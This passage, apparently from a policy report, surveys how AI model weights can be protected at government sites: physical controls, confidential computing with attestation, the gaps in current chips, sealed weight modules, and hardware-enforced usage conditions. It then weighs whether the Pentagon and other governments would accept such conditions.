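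Defences against someone carrying the weights out on a drive are mostly physical. Staff can remove the USB ports or fill them with glue, ban phones and other devices from the room, search people at the door and require them to work in pairs. Under RAND's SL5, people also carry approved data out only on media with less than a hundredth of the capacity needed for the weights. But sites can't ban large drives entirely, because they need a way to bring in new models. The weights of o3 reached Los Alamos in briefcases, and the SL5 draft requires encrypted drives for any transfer over that capacity limit.

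### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a drive or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. At that point, an administrator with full control of the server can usually read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. It runs the model in a protected area of the hardware that the server's own administrators can't look into. In a typical arrangement:

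1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the encrypted file to the site, but keeps the key.
2. When the server starts, the chip computes a cryptographic hash of the software it has loaded.
3. The chip signs this hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. The signed statement is called an attestation.
4. A key server checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the hash matches software the developer has approved.
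5. If both are correct, the key server releases the decryption key in a form that only the protected area can open.
6. The chip decrypts the weights inside the protected area, runs the model and lets out only the answers.

If someone changes the software to copy the weights to a drive, the hash changes and the key never arrives. The same check could block retraining, or the removal of a filter if the developer makes the filter part of the approved software. Gekker and colleagues point out that a developer could use this method to run a closed model on hardware it doesn't own and still control the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have endorsed the general idea. Microsoft is working on it with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic. The same pairs of companies put GPT-4 and Claude on government clouds, but neither pair is known to use confidential computing there.

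The fourth step is harder on an isolated network because the chip can't contact the developer's headquarters. The key server has to be inside the network, and whoever runs it has a lot of power. If the agency runs it, the agency can approve any software it likes, including software that copies the weights. If the developer's cleared staff run it, they can refuse to release the key the next time the server restarts. Anthropic had no way to switch off Claude Gov on the Pentagon's network, but would have had one if its staff had run the key server.

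### Gaps in today's chips

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that current AI chips control access to their memory but don't encrypt its contents, because decrypting the weights for every calculation would be too slow. Somebody who can attach probes to the hardware may therefore still be able to read the weights. The protection also has to cover every part of the system that handles the weights, so one older chip in the group can break it. Using the protection slows the model's answers by roughly 10% to 20%, and most models run without it.

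Thiergart and colleagues add that the protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on the server's main processor, so a flaw there could expose the weights. An attacker might also leak data by combining operations that are each permitted, and current products have no mechanism to prevent this. Manufacturers don't promise any protection against physical attacks.

How much that last gap matters depends on who the thief is. Foreign agents would have to get past the guards at a classified site to open a server, while the agency that owns the site could open one at any time. Today's confidential computing helps protect the weights from outsiders and dishonest administrators, but it can't reliably stop a government that decides to extract them from its own machines.

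Jain and colleagues built CloakLM, software that scatters the weights around the chip's memory so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble. They aim to make theft harder, not impossible, and they assume that the server's operating system is trustworthy, so CloakLM would do little against a host who controls that system.

### Sealed hardware

A more ambitious idea is what Gekker and colleagues call a secure weight module, a device that would store the weights and do all the model's calculations behind a tamper-resistant barrier. It would have no general-purpose operating system and would accept only a few kinds of request, such as answering a prompt. If its sensors detected drilling or probing, it would erase its secrets. Banks and internet security companies already keep their most important cryptographic keys in small devices of this kind, but a module for AI would have to contain something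 close to a full AI chip.

RAND sketched a similar device for SL5 and expected models running on a customer's premises to use it. RAND's version would also allow limited fine-tuning, with hardware restrictions to stop anyone from extracting the weights through repeated training requests. An agency could then teach a model the agency's own vocabulary without holding a readable copy of the weights.

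Nobody has yet built a sealed module to protect the weights. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates of 18 months to four years for casings that can resist a capable state, and they think the complete module is probably several years from being ready for use. The module also wouldn't stop a customer from putting millions of questions to the model and training another model to imitate the answers, and on a closed network the developer wouldn't see this happening.

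Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose hardware that could also enforce rules about how people use it. They would seal each AI chip in a casing with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. One use is "controlled deployment", in which a developer's model runs on chips that another state controls. That state could use the model privately, without the developer being able to take it back, but couldn't copy it, alter it or remove its safeguards.

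The same hardware could enforce stricter terms. It might block certain work without a current licence, or disable the chip unless somebody installed an update about every three months. Tampering with the casing would erase the chip's keys and could also burn out the chip. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open to inspection, so that a government could check it for hidden functions. They are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to be less secure.

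### Would a government accept hardware with conditions?

Controlled deployment would benefit the government too. Foreign theft of a leading model harms the country as well as the company, and a developer might supply a more capable model if it knew that nobody could copy it. The controls would also protect the government's prompts from the developer, which was one of the main attractions of Claude Gov.

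The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that the Pentagon would refuse most conditions on use. It feared that the company could shut off a running model, and an expiring licence would actually let a developer do that. Compulsory updates would have a similar effect on an isolated network, where somebody has to carry each update in. The government's lawyers could also argue that the D.C. Circuit's ruling on trained refusals covers a chip that blocks tasks.

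Commanders would also have a practical objection, because a casing that erases its keys when it detects an attack might also erase them after a hard knock in a vehicle or a faulty sensor reading. Staff in a data centre could switch to a spare, but troops in the field may not have one.

The Pentagon would be more likely to accept a narrower design, in which the hardware prevented anyone from copying the weights but set no limits on prompts and no expiry date. The agency could hold the keys needed to restart the model, so that it kept working during a dispute with the developer, and the chips could be set to accept new software only if both sides had signed it. Neither side could then change or stop the system alone. The Pentagon might still object to the developer's veto over new software, because the agency couldn't loosen a filter without the developer's permission. Google has reportedly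 agreed to adjust its filters at the government's request, so the Pentagon would have little reason to accept such a veto from another developer.

Other countries may have less choice. A government that can't build a leading model might accept a sealed American one over a much weaker alternative, particularly if it could inspect the hardware and nobody could switch the model off from abroad. It would still depend on the United States for the next version. France, which reportedly chose Mistral partly because of the reach of American law, would probably prefer to hold the weights itself.
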